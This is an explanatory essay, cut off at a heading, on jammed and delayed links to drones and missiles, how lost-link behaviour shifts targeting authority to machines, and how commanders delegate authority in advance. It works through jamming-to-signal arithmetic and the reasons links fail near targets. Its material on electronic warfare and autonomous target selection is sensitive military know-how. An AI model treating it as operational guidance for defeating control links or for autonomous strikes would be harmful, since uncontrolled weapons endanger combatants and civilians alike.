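# Jammed and delayed communications, machine authority in war, and the orders commanders give in advance

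## What a control link carries and what is lost when it fails

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, boat, ground vehicle or munition with nobody aboard. A person elsewhere steers most of them and decides what to attack over a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the machine and pictures and data back. Communications denial occurs when enemy jamming, terrain, distance or water prevents a force from exchanging messages when it needs to. If the weapon is already on its way, the person in charge can no longer choose the target, make corrections or cancel the attack. The machine then does whatever somebody arranged before launch, or whatever its hardware happens to do. Long before such machines existed, commanders had the same problem with officers they could not reach, and they dealt with it by writing orders in advance.

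### The decisions in one strike

A common case today is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its camera and that often carries an explosive charge. Jajcay (2025), who served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas, describes a strike in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. When a request comes in, the pilot puts on goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera and flies the drone toward a target up to 10 kilometres away. The drone has no compass or satellite receiver, so the pilot relies on knowledge of the ground and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually sees the same picture and the feeds of other aircraft watching the target. On a good day, the drone hits about 15 minutes after the request. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International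 Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, a typical mission takes three to six people for one drone, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

Between them these people settle five questions:

- where to fly, meaning the route, the height and the direction of approach;
- where to search, such as which road or which row of houses;
- what an object is, for instance a working tank or one that burned out last week;
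- whether to attack it;
- whether to stop, which stays open until the moment of impact.

Some decisions about an attack can be made earlier than others. A planner can draw a route the day before. A commander can also name a road to search in advance, and sometimes the exact vehicle to hit. But the decision whether to stop has to wait, because stopping is meant as a response to something nobody expected, such as an ambulance pulling up beside the target. That decision needs a person who can see the scene late in the flight and still get a command through.

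### Three signals

A radio-controlled drone depends on two signals going in opposite directions, which people refer to together as "the link." Many drones also use another signal that does not come from the operator.

A control link carries commands from the controller to a receiver on the drone, and video from a transmitter on the drone to the operator's goggles or screen. If commands stop arriving, the operator may still see the video but cannot control the drone. If the video stops, the operator can still steer but cannot see where the drone is heading, identify an object, or notice a reason to call off the attack. The receiver and transmitter are separate pieces of equipment, so one can fail while the other still works. About a quarter of the drones that reached Jajcay's team had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the command receiver or the video transmitter.

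With satellite positioning systems such as the American GPS, a receiver on the drone calculates its position from timing signals that satellites broadcast, without involving the operator. Jamming those signals did not affect the drones in the strike above, which had no such receiver. But a drone that flies to set coordinates depends almost entirely on the signals, and Russia has built equipment specifically to block them, such as the Pole-21 jammer described in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian FPV drone neutralizes Russian EW system*. EW, or electronic warfare, is the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy, and the defences against this.

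A control link can sometimes make up for the loss of satellite navigation. The Shahed, a long-range attack drone, normally flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. UNITED24 Media reported the discovery of a Chinese radio modem in one, of a type that lets several drones pass signals along a chain. Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet, thinks Russian operators could use the modem to steer the drone by hand on its final approach when GPS jamming is strong.

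The loss of positioning also undermines the usual safeguards against the loss of commands. A drone instructed to fly home if contact ends must be able to work out where home is. An engagement area, outside which a weapon may not attack, is set before launch as a boundary in coordinates. A weapon with no satellite signal and no other means of navigation cannot determine whether it is inside that boundary. If an enemy jams the control link and satellite positioning at once, a fallback that depends on satellite positioning will fail along with the link.

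### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer is a transmitter that puts noise on the frequency a receiver is tuned to. The noise has to be strong enough at the receiver, not where the operator stands, and signal strength at the receiver usually depends more on distance than on transmitter power.

The reason is the inverse-square rule. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over an imaginary sphere, and in the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) the power density at any point is the transmitted power divided by the surface area of that sphere, or P / 4πR². Double the distance R and a quarter of the strength remains. For a drone that hears both its controller and a jammer, the 4π cancels:

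jamming ÷ commands = (jammer power ÷ controller power) × (distance to controller ÷ distance to jammer)²

If a 1-watt controller is 10 kilometres from a drone and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jamming arrives 1,000 times stronger than the commands. The jammer has ten times the power, and being ten times closer multiplies its strength at the drone by another 100.

Now put the jammer beside the target, 11 kilometres from the controller, and fly the drone straight at it.

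| Drone to controller | Drone to jammer | Jamming compared with commands |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 km | 8.4 km | about equal |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | 10 times stronger |
| 10 km | 1 km | 1,000 times stronger |
| 10.5 km | 0.5 km | about 4,400 times stronger |
| 10.9 km | 0.1 km | about 119,000 times stronger |

Armies put jammers next to the things they want to protect, so the jamming grows a hundredfold over a weapon's last kilometre to the target, while the operator's commands hardly weaken. The link therefore tends to fail just when someone has to decide whether this is the right vehicle and whether to hit it.

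The same jammer does far less harm to the video. Jamming acts on the receiving antenna, which for video is back with the operator. If the drone transmits video at 1 watt from 10 kilometres away, and the jammer is 11 kilometres away, the jamming signal is only about eight times stronger than the video at the operator's antenna. A pilot can therefore still watch an attack without being able to steer the drone. Something like this appears in the footage behind Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. The drone's display shows a signal-loss warning several times during the flight, yet Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video, which means the drone was still transmitting it.

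A very weak jammer can work if it is close enough to its target. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Disables Russian Molniya Strike UAV with Electronic Warfare* describes a Russian Molniya-2 attack drone that lost control and crashed as a Ukrainian drone came close to it. The Ukrainian drone may have carried a low-power jammer tuned to the narrow band that the Molniya's control link was using. Nobody has confirmed this, but the relationship between signal strength and distance makes it plausible.

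The calculation above favours the jammer by assuming that all of its power falls on the channel the drone is using. Many control links hop between frequencies, and an enemy who cannot follow the hops has to spread noise over the whole band. Ten watts spread evenly over 100 channels puts a tenth of a watt on each, and the jammer's advantage at 1 kilometre drops from 1,000 to 10. A well-designed receiver may still work at that level. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen found that Russian jamming was mostly broadband noise of this sort, and concluded that it had not broken Ukraine's use of small drones, because Ukrainian teams kept changing frequencies and adding spare receivers.

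Jajcay's own figures are much worse. The team lost 31% of its sorties to enemy electronic warfare, about 3% to Ukrainian jammers switched on without warning, and at least 3% to interference from other drones. Radio problems therefore ended more than a third of all sorties, while 43% hit their target. These figures come from one team flying cheap analogue drones, few of which could hop frequencies, so they do not really contradict Schwennesen. An army can sustain its drone force while losing a third of its sorties if the drones are cheap enough.

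Even without jamming, an attacker can lose contact with a vehicle as it approaches its target or hides. The frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and tall buildings block them. This is more likely when a drone flies low, as it must to hit something on the ground. Even over perfectly level ground, the curve of the Earth limits the range. A straight line from a 2-metre mast reaches a drone at a height of 100 metres from about 40 kilometres away, but a drone at 5 metres from only 13. Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves of these frequencies within centimetres, so a submerged vehicle without a cable has to use sound, which carries little data and takes almost seven seconds to travel 10 kilometres.

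Some Ukrainian and Russian units now fly drones controlled through optical fibre that unreels behind them. Radio jamming and hills don't block the signal, but the fibre can snag or tangle.

### Delay

A control link can work perfectly and still be too slow. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and the arrival of the operator's response, and physical limits make part of it unavoidable.

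Large drones that fly beyond the horizon often use a geostationary satellite, which keeps pace with the Earth's rotation at about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. Video travels up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the operator's command returns by the same route. These four legs total about 143,000 kilometres and take 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. A better radio cannot shorten this delay, during which a vehicle driving at 100 km/h covers 13 metres. Real systems are slower because equipment has to compress and relay the video. Operators also need time to react, and if one takes a second, the vehicle travels another 28 metres.

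A half-second delay on the link makes it much harder for a person to steer a weapon into a truck by hand, but it does not affect the choice of which truck to attack. Latency is therefore a reason to give the final steering to the machine, while the person can still choose the target. If the link fails completely, the person loses control of both.

### What the weapon does next

An uncrewed system's lost-link behaviour is what it is programmed to do when its control link fails. It can take three broad forms, which differ in how many of the five decisions they leave to the machine.

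When its control link fails, a weapon can stop or return. It may land, circle, fly home or destroy itself, without deliberately attacking anyone. Many drones stop only by accident. According to CSIS, most current systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when cut off from their operators. Stopping is not always harmless, because a falling drone still has its explosive on board when it lands.

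A weapon that loses its control link can still finish a strike that a person has already chosen. This takes terminal guidance, which is onboard steering in the last part of the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, could go on pursuing a selected target after the data connection failed. Jajcay's pilots had a cruder method. When they expected to lose the signal near the ground, they climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. In both cases a person has chosen the target but can no longer call off the strike.

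Alternatively, the weapon can choose its own target. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, according to Just Security. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says in the same passage that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy for an entire mission. In this arrangement, the machine identifies objects and determines whether to attack them, and often where to look for them.

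The usual names for these degrees of independence come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive now due for revision. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected, though it may track, prioritise and home in on them by itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These categories are American, and international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

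This scheme depends on target selection, the decision about which particular object or person to attack. A weapon that loses its link and completes its dive is still semi-autonomous, since a person picked the target. The hard cases involve "specific groups". The directive accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group but not a general type of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may then hunt for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is hard to say how they differ from drones ordered to attack any tank in the area. A person with a working link could look and decide, but if the link is lost, whether the drones may attack the single tanks depends on how the brigade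 described the target before launch and how long that description stayed true.

### Authority by decision and authority by default

Decision authority is the right to decide a question, such as which target to strike or whether to stop, without asking anyone else. A machine can gain it in two ways.

A commander can give a weapon authority to attack before launch. The commander expects the link to fail, knows what the weapon will do after that, and accepts the result within stated limits of place, time and type of target. For military units, Chan, Santry and Hawkins treat this as ordinary planning in *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (C2 is command and control). Some losses of contact are foreseeable, as when a unit goes silent to stay hidden or a drone flies beyond line of sight, so somebody has to delegate authority beforehand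 to whoever will be cut off. Sometimes people instead withhold authority from a machine that could act alone. In a 2023 interview, the head of the American company Anduril said that its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, still needs an operator's decision before it attacks. Just Security concludes from such cases that a weapon's autonomy depends both on what it can do and on a choice to let it act.

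Authority can also pass to the weapon by default, because it keeps operating and nobody is able to intervene. The clearest example is an operator-supervised weapon, which relies on a person at the other end of a link to stop it. If the link fails and the weapon has no instruction to stop, it continues to select and engage targets without supervision. The commander approved a supervised weapon and now has an unsupervised one, although nobody has changed its settings or issued an order.

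Unplanned losses of contact make this more likely, partly because people are slow to notice them. Chan and colleagues remark that soldiers often do not realise their radios are affected. Links also drop in and out, as in the Ukrainian footage with its repeated warnings, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of silence count as a lost link. An engineer who picks that number without a commander's involvement has partly decided when the machine acts alone.

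The two routes can look identical to an observer, because in both a weapon out of contact hits something. One disputed case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that a 2021 United Nations report placed in Libya's civil war. Some analysts call its use there fully autonomous, since it reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A missing connection does not show whether a person had picked those targets earlier, had allowed the drone to pick them, or had never considered the matter.

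An order can give a machine authority by default without looking reckless. Jajcay's superiors sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on in the target area, accepting that contact would probably fail. They did not need to decide what the drones should do afterwards, since those drones could only crash. The same order, given to a team whose drones can search for targets on their own, would let the drones choose the target without anyone having said they could.

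## How commanders wrote orders for people out of contact

For most of history, superiors could not reach a distant officer. Captain Arthur Phillip left Britain in 1787 with orders to found a colony at Botany Bay. On arrival he judged Sydney Cove a better site and put the colony there. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an Australian article on naval command, presents Phillip's case as typical of the period. Captains received an aim, resources and some limits, and decided everything else themselves because the communications of the time allowed nothing more.

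Admirals could also lose contact with their captains during a battle, when smoke hid their signal flags. Before Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson told his captains in writing that if they could not see or understand his signals, none of them could go very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. The order states when it applies and gives an action that suits any captain, wherever his ship was. Nelson could keep it short because he had already discussed the plan with them. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* uses Trafalgar to argue for equally simple orders in naval forces that expect poor communications.

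### From the Prussian army to current doctrine

After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers looked for a way to command large forces spread over wide battlefields. According to the history in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), they realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond faster if they had authority to act on what they saw.

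Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he issued only essential orders and left tactical details to subordinates. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening spoils his subordinates' work and takes on more tasks than one person can finish. His method became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. An officer received a goal, the resources for it and a time limit, and could depart from earlier directives if the situation required it. Prussia used the method in three wars between 1864 and 1871, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

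The US Army's field regulations of 1905 contain a similar rule. If an order will take a long time to arrive, or its writer cannot foresee the circumstances, the writer should avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave the means open.

The American and British armies took up the German method as official doctrine in the 1980s, while preparing to fight a larger Soviet force in Europe. Its English name is mission command, a way of commanding in which superiors state the purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to act. The current definitions differ in emphasis:

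- The U.S. Army defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".
- The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* founds it on "the clear expression of intent by commanders and the freedom of subordinates to act".
- The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) describes it as "empowerment in accordance with intent, direction and the mission assigned".

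NATO keeps mission command among the tenets of its senior doctrine, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Doctrine bitesize AJP-01*.

People use the term "mission command" in two senses (NDU Press, 2017). In the narrower sense, taken from American joint doctrine, it is a way to command units that are cut off from their superiors and carry on with their last mission orders. The wider sense, which also appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), includes the culture and organisation that make this possible.

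The Australian Defence Force gives the clearest rule for losing contact. A subordinate whose situation has changed should report it and recommend a course of action, if time allows. If the commander is out of reach, or an opportunity is about to disappear, the subordinate should depart from the plan where necessary and report as soon as possible afterwards. A subordinate who is unsure whether to ask first or seize the opportunity should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. Missing an opportunity through inaction deserves more blame than an honest misjudgement. Officers who lose contact should therefore start making decisions themselves, whereas most of the drones in the previous section crashed when they lost their link.

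### What an intent statement contains

A commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide action when orders no longer fit the situation. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the wider force. The end state describes the conditions that should exist when it finishes. Australian commanders normally add any important constraints and a method, which sets out the main things the force has to accomplish. They should write the statement themselves, deliver it in person where possible, and keep it to a few brief paragraphs.

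An invented order to a company commander, a captain with about a hundred soldiers, might read:

> The purpose is to stop enemy reinforcements from reaching the town before the brigade attacks it at 06:00 tomorrow. The method is to deny the river crossing to enemy vehicles. Keep the bridge standing if you can, because the brigade will need it. The end state is that at 06:00 no enemy vehicles have crossed, the brigade has a usable crossing, and civilians can still leave by the south road.

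The order leaves the captain to decide where to put the anti-tank missiles, which route to take and when to open fire, because those decisions depend on ground that the brigade commander has not seen. Suppose the captain arrives and finds the enemy preparing to use a ford two kilometres upstream instead of the bridge. An order only to "hold the bridge" would keep a hundred soldiers at the bridge. Because this order states its purpose, the captain can move most of them to the ford without asking. The words "if you can" also rank stopping the vehicles above saving the bridge, so the captain knows which to put first if the two conflict.

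During the 1991 Gulf War, American planners did not know whether Turkey would let them fly from its territory. They ordered the wing waiting there to open a second front in northern Iraq whenever it became possible, and gave it three tasks: attack the northern air bases, tie down Iraqi ground forces near the border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Brigadier General Lee Downer, who commanded the wing, decided how to carry them out. The wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day under this arrangement, although higher command could still assign particular missions.

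The order that Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb received on 11 September 2001 was at the other extreme. It was three words, passed down by telephone: "go help Americans". Webb had seven large rescue-capable helicopters on the American east coast, and their crews worked under that order for a week. This was a very easy case, although the U.S. Air Force presents it as model mission command. Everybody involved agreed on what helping meant, and the helicopters were not attacking anyone. An equally short order to a bomber crew would leave out nearly everything the crew needed to know.

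### What has to exist first

An intent statement can be brief only because its reader already knows most of what it omits. The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command, and the Australians list the same seven plus verification. Four of these principles describe the people involved and their relationships.

Competence comes first, because subordinates who know only one method gain little from the freedom to choose. Commanders are supposed to assess their subordinates' competence continually and delegate accordingly.

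A commander must trust subordinates to make sensible choices, and they must trust the commander to support them when they make an honest mistake. The UK Ministry of Defence calls trust a prerequisite and says people can develop it only through shared experience, training and testing, so it takes longer to build than any order takes to write.

Shared understanding means the commander and subordinate have the same picture of the problem, the surroundings and the risks. The Australian Defence Force warns that without it, the commander imagines a different battle from the one the subordinate is fighting. Australian subordinates check their understanding by giving a backbrief, in which they explain their task and plan to the commander before setting out. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to understand the intent of commanders two levels above them, so that a captain who loses touch with the battalion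 still knows what the brigade is trying to do.

Disciplined initiative is the duty to act for the purpose of an order when its details stop working. It is disciplined because the subordinate first asks whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation, and whether the action furthers what the higher commander wants. A captain who chases a beaten enemy across the river may win a small fight but leave the ford unguarded. According to the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991*, the British Army's principles also include a responsibility to act, so subordinates cannot use their freedom of action as a reason to do nothing.

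The Australians add a principle, verification, which requires commanders to keep checking on the people they have trusted. They say mission command is not "set and forget". When commanders lose communications, they can no longer check, and the outcome depends on how well they judged their subordinates beforehand.

### Rules of engagement

An intent statement sets out what people should achieve. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and with what permission they may use force. Commanders write them with legal advisers, drawing on the law of armed conflict, government policy and the needs of the operation. The rules can restrict force more than the law does, but they cannot permit anything the law forbids. For instance, a government can forbid attacks on a lawful target because it is too close to a neutral country's border.

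In peacetime or a tense standoff, the rules mostly concern self-defence. American forces may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against them or people they have orders to protect. They may also respond to hostile intent, the threat of imminent force. A missile in flight is plainly a hostile act. Hostile intent takes judgement. A fighter that turns toward a ship and switches on its targeting radar, for example, may be attacking or only trying to intimidate the crew. On Australian warships, an officer making decisions delegated by the captain always keeps the right to use force in self-defence and tells the captain afterwards, according to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*.

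In open war, a government usually declares the enemy's forces hostile. Troops may then attack those forces without waiting for a hostile act, and the hard part is identifying them. American rules usually require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object in view is a lawful military target.

Air defence crews get this as one of three settings:

- weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a direct order;
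- weapons tight: fire only at aircraft identified as hostile;
- weapons free: fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly.

The settings differ most in how a crew must treat an aircraft it cannot identify. A crew cut off from the wider radar network identifies fewer aircraft from either side. It will therefore shoot less under weapons tight and more under weapons free, where some of the additional targets will be its own side's aircraft.

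Higher commanders commonly reserve for themselves decisions about using certain weapons, attacking near a border, and carrying out strikes likely to kill many civilians. Even under mission command, such decisions in the US Air Force stay with the senior joint commander unless a written order delegates them.

Reserving a decision for a senior official can cause harmful delays, as happened in Bosnia. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French troops serving with the United Nations near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but only the UN Secretary-General's special representative could approve a strike. The representative took several hours while trying to arrange a political solution, and many French soldiers were injured during the wait. By the time approval came, bad weather and trouble finding the guns again had ended the mission. The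 U.S. Air Force cites this as a failure caused by holding authority at too high a level. But there were real political reasons for holding it there, and the radios were working for most of the delay.

Suppose the brigade's rules forbid the captain at the river from firing artillery within 500 metres of houses unless the brigade approves. At two in the morning, enemy tanks gather among the houses on the far bank, and jamming cuts the radio. Breaking up the attack before it starts would fit the intent, but only artillery could do it. Because the captain can't reach the brigade, a rule meant as a requirement to ask first becomes a ban, and the captain must wait and fight at the water's edge.

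What a commander may do when out of contact also depends on how the force drafts its rules. American standing rules generally let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic that a superior has not restricted. Some other forces write their rules mainly as lists of permissions, so an officer out of contact may do only what the list already grants. Under either kind of rules, anyone who wants the captain to have the artillery after the radio fails must say so beforehand.

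### Acting unless told not to

Navies use command by negation, also called command by veto. A commander delegates certain decisions to a subordinate, who makes them without asking but keeps the commander informed. The commander intervenes only to change or stop something.

Until the Second World War, a ship's captain could sleep a few metres from the bridge and get there before most situations had developed. Radar then brought in more information than anyone could handle on a bridge, and aircraft and guided missiles cut the time for a response to seconds. No captain could stay awake and informed around the clock, so captains began letting trained warfare officers decide on the use of weapons. In the late 1970s Captain Stuart Landersman of the US Navy extended the idea to whole groups of ships. Under the composite warfare commander concept, separate officers run the defence against aircraft,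 ships and submarines beneath one overall commander. The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) recounts the concept's origin.

The written part lists the delegated powers, their limits, and planned responses that are triggered by particular threats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018), as quoted in the Australian article, requires subordinates to act "without delay" once a function is delegated to them. A veto stops or changes a single action, while the delegation as a whole shrinks or grows with the level of danger, the readiness of the weapons, and whether the captain is in the operations room. Captains delegate mainly for defence and routine procedures, because subordinates usually have time to ask before attacking.

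Command by negation assumes that the commander is present or in contact, even though it needs fewer messages and is often described as a way to fight with poor communications. Silence counts as approval, so a subordinate whose radio has failed cannot tell whether the commander agrees. The subordinate can keep using the delegated powers, but the commander can no longer veto their use. The same thing happens with an operator-supervised weapon when its link fails. An order that relies on negation therefore also needs to state which powers continue if nobody can object.

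### Letters to submarine commanders

Britain keeps at least one of its four nuclear missile submarines hidden at sea at all times. On taking office, each prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine's commanding officer, to guide the officer if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. These are commonly known as letters of last resort, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe.

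The contents are secret. The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the people involved, describes the choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander's judgement, or placing the submarine under an ally's command. The third choice goes beyond ordinary mission command because it lets the commander decide the purpose as well as the means.

Before opening the letter, a submarine's crew works through a series of checks to establish that Britain has suffered a nuclear attack and that neither the prime minister nor a nominated deputy can give an order. By Hennessy's account, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Silence alone is not enough, because a submarine on patrol listens but avoids transmitting, and the crew could mistake a faulty receiver for an attack. Checking several independent signs makes them much less likely to open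 the letter because of an equipment fault.

When a prime minister leaves office, officials normally destroy the letter unopened and the successor writes a new one. Once a commander has opened a letter, there is no publicly known point at which its instructions expire. If the prime minister who wrote it is dead and the chain of command is gone, there may be nobody left with the authority to cancel it.

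### Authority that begins when contact ends

The US Air Force now expects an enemy to bombard its large air bases with missiles, so it plans to spread aircraft over many small bases and keep moving them. It tells these scattered units to expect to lose contact with higher command, and it tells commanders to settle what powers the units will have before operations begin.

An order can grant a power permanently, for a limited time, or on a condition. A conditions-based authority is a power granted to a subordinate in advance that takes effect only if a stated condition is met, such as loss of contact. *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, an article from the Air Force's university press, recommends that central commanders specify "conditional authorities" and pass them down.

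Commanders write down the authority they are delegating, who receives it and the condition under which it applies. Air Force doctrine leaves the exact trigger and end point to whoever writes the order. A hypothetical order might let a base commander attack targets on an approved list after six hours without contact on any channel, until contact returns or 48 hours pass.

Even with a clause that simple, someone has to decide whether a garbled message counts as contact. The order should also tell the base commander whether to recall aircraft that are already on their way to their targets when the radio comes back. The 48-hour limit matters because nobody at the cut-off base can update the approved list as it ages.

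The Air Force also limits who can receive such powers. It says control should not go below a level that has the staff, expertise and communications to exercise it, and that nuclear operations are poorly suited to decentralisation because they demand uniformity. Britain's letters do delegate nuclear decisions, but they cover a situation in which no higher level survives, whereas American airmen expect to regain contact with theirs.

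### Praise for delegation, habits of control

Critics have complained for decades that good communications undo mission command. In *Controlling C3* (1990), Abel, a US Coast Guard lieutenant, argued that officers on the scene act less boldly when they know that superiors as high as the president can overrule them. The U.S. Air Force concedes that its doctrine praised decentralisation throughout the last few decades while the service centralised at every level.

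During the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, Strategic Air Command planned most of the B-52 missions from its headquarters in Nebraska. It sent successive formations in from the same direction, at the same altitude, and out by the same routes. It also told crews when they could jam enemy radar and how steeply to bank after releasing their bombs. Crews knew the instructions were contributing to losses, but headquarters would not listen. North Vietnamese defences shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers. The command had trained for nuclear war, where strict obedience to a central plan made sense, and it kept that habit in a campaign that needed adjustment every night.

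Senior officers have tried to bring daily practice closer to the official praise for mission command. According to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of Army training and doctrine, made it a near-term priority and wanted doctrine to define it clearly. The Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) reported that General Charles Brown, then head of the Air Force, wrote that putting mission command into doctrine does not create the culture, and that people first need daily practice in simple situations.

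Commanders do have reasons to keep decisions to themselves. Doing so is sensible protection if their superiors blame them for failures they could not have prevented. They may also know more than their subordinates. Since about the 1980s, Australian naval headquarters ashore have often had a fuller picture than any single ship. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that navies can no longer send captains over the horizon with broad orders, because modern war requires coordination across great distances. It calls mission command in the US Navy "more an article of faith than a demonstrated concept". That is a fair criticism of the evidence generally, because the official publications support mission command with selected stories and nobody has counted how often cut-off subordinates chose badly.

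The usual view is that the right amount of delegation depends on the situation and the subordinate. In 2024 the Australian Defence Force stopped treating mission command as its single command concept. It now places mission command at one end of a spectrum and prescriptive command (detailed orders and strict compliance) at the other, though it still leans toward mission command. Its example is General John Monash's attack at Hamel in 1918. Monash let subordinates change the plan during preparation, but once the fighting began he insisted that everyone follow it exactly, because tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft had to move together. The attack succeeded in 93 minutes. The U.S. Army likewise recommends tighter control for a river crossing under fire and looser control for a pursuit. The British decide partly by how much freedom a particular subordinate can handle.

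This reply works well as long as the commander can choose how much control to keep. Jamming can take that choice away an hour into an operation where there were good reasons for tight control, and subordinates who have always waited for instructions will probably go on waiting. Admiral Ernest King warned American naval officers in January 1941, before the United States entered the war, that people who are used to detailed orders become afraid to act without them. A commander who keeps tight control therefore still has to decide, and rehearse, what happens if that control is lost.

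### What a person adds to an order

Each of these orders leaves out something the reader has to supply. The captain at the river, for example, moves to the ford, which the order never mentioned.

A person may also notice that an order no longer serves its purpose. If the brigade captures the town at three in the morning, its vehicles will appear on the far bank, and the captain will see that there is nothing left to block, even if the order didn't mention that event. But people can miss such changes. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant sent to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944 with orders never to surrender, kept fighting until 1974. He took the leaflets announcing the end of the war for enemy tricks, and stopped only when a former commanding officer flew in and cancelled the orders in person. The orders had contained no condition that would end them, and an enemy could have faked almost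 any message cancelling them.

A subordinate can refuse an unlawful order. The law of armed conflict binds the person who carries out an order as well as the one who gives it, and being ordered to murder civilians is no excuse for doing so. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American soldiers were killing villagers when Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the people he was trying to rescue. Many soldiers on the ground had gone along with the killing, so having a person carry out orders doesn't guarantee that an unlawful one will be refused, but it does make refusal possible.

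A subordinate can explain a decision afterwards. The Australian rule that lets an officer depart from the plan also requires the officer to report at the earliest opportunity. When the radio comes back, the brigade commander can ask the captain why the company left the bridge, what it saw at the ford and how the captain understood the order. The commander can then tell whether the captain misjudged the situation or the order was unclear, and can write the next order differently.

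## Weapons that searched without a link, 1980s to 2003

Unlike an officer who loses contact, a missile cannot go back to the purpose of an order and has only the instructions loaded before launch. Armed forces accepted weapons with this limit long before modern AI. Some American weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute (CNAS (2021)). Most of these weapons home in on a target that a person has already picked. Crews generally cannot recall them after firing, Lipton (2023) reported in The New York Times.

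A few weapons also had to find their own targets. The US Army designed one missile to carry six small munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of tanks, where each would search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. Whoever launches a weapon like this has to specify in advance the signature to look for (a measurable feature that marks a target), the area to search, and how long the search may last.

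### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile, a small pilotless jet with a warhead. It is best known for hitting buildings, but its first non-nuclear version was meant to sink ships. That version entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

Planners could write out the missile's whole flight beforehand for an attack on a building, including every turn, climb and change of speed. *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, by Hatch, Luber and Walker, describes that process from the point of view of a laboratory that helped develop the missile. But a ship will probably have moved by the time the missile arrives.

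The US Navy wanted to hit ships about 250 nautical miles (460 km) away. The launching ship had no equipment that could find and identify a target at that distance or send the missile corrections in flight. The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and update its missiles in flight, but American submarine doctrine ruled this out, according to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) on Naval Gazing, a naval history blog that relies largely on the historian Norman Friedman. The US Navy instead completed all communication before launch. It gathered reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders, estimated how far each ship had moved since its last report, and sent the resulting picture to the launching ship by satellite.

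The Navy tested the idea in exercises called Outlaw Shark, which simulated launches in the Mediterranean and involved a surface ship, a submarine and a ground station in Naples. Hatch and colleagues say the exercises showed that such targeting was feasible. In the finished system, a computer on the ship or submarine selected a search pattern for each shot and calculated the probability of success.

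The missile flew most of the way on its own navigation, then began to weave from side to side some distance before the target's expected position. The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* says that during this phase a passive receiver scanned for enemy radar transmissions and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship. The missile could fly about 450 nautical miles, but searching this way used up fuel and cut its effective range to about 250.

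### How target information ages

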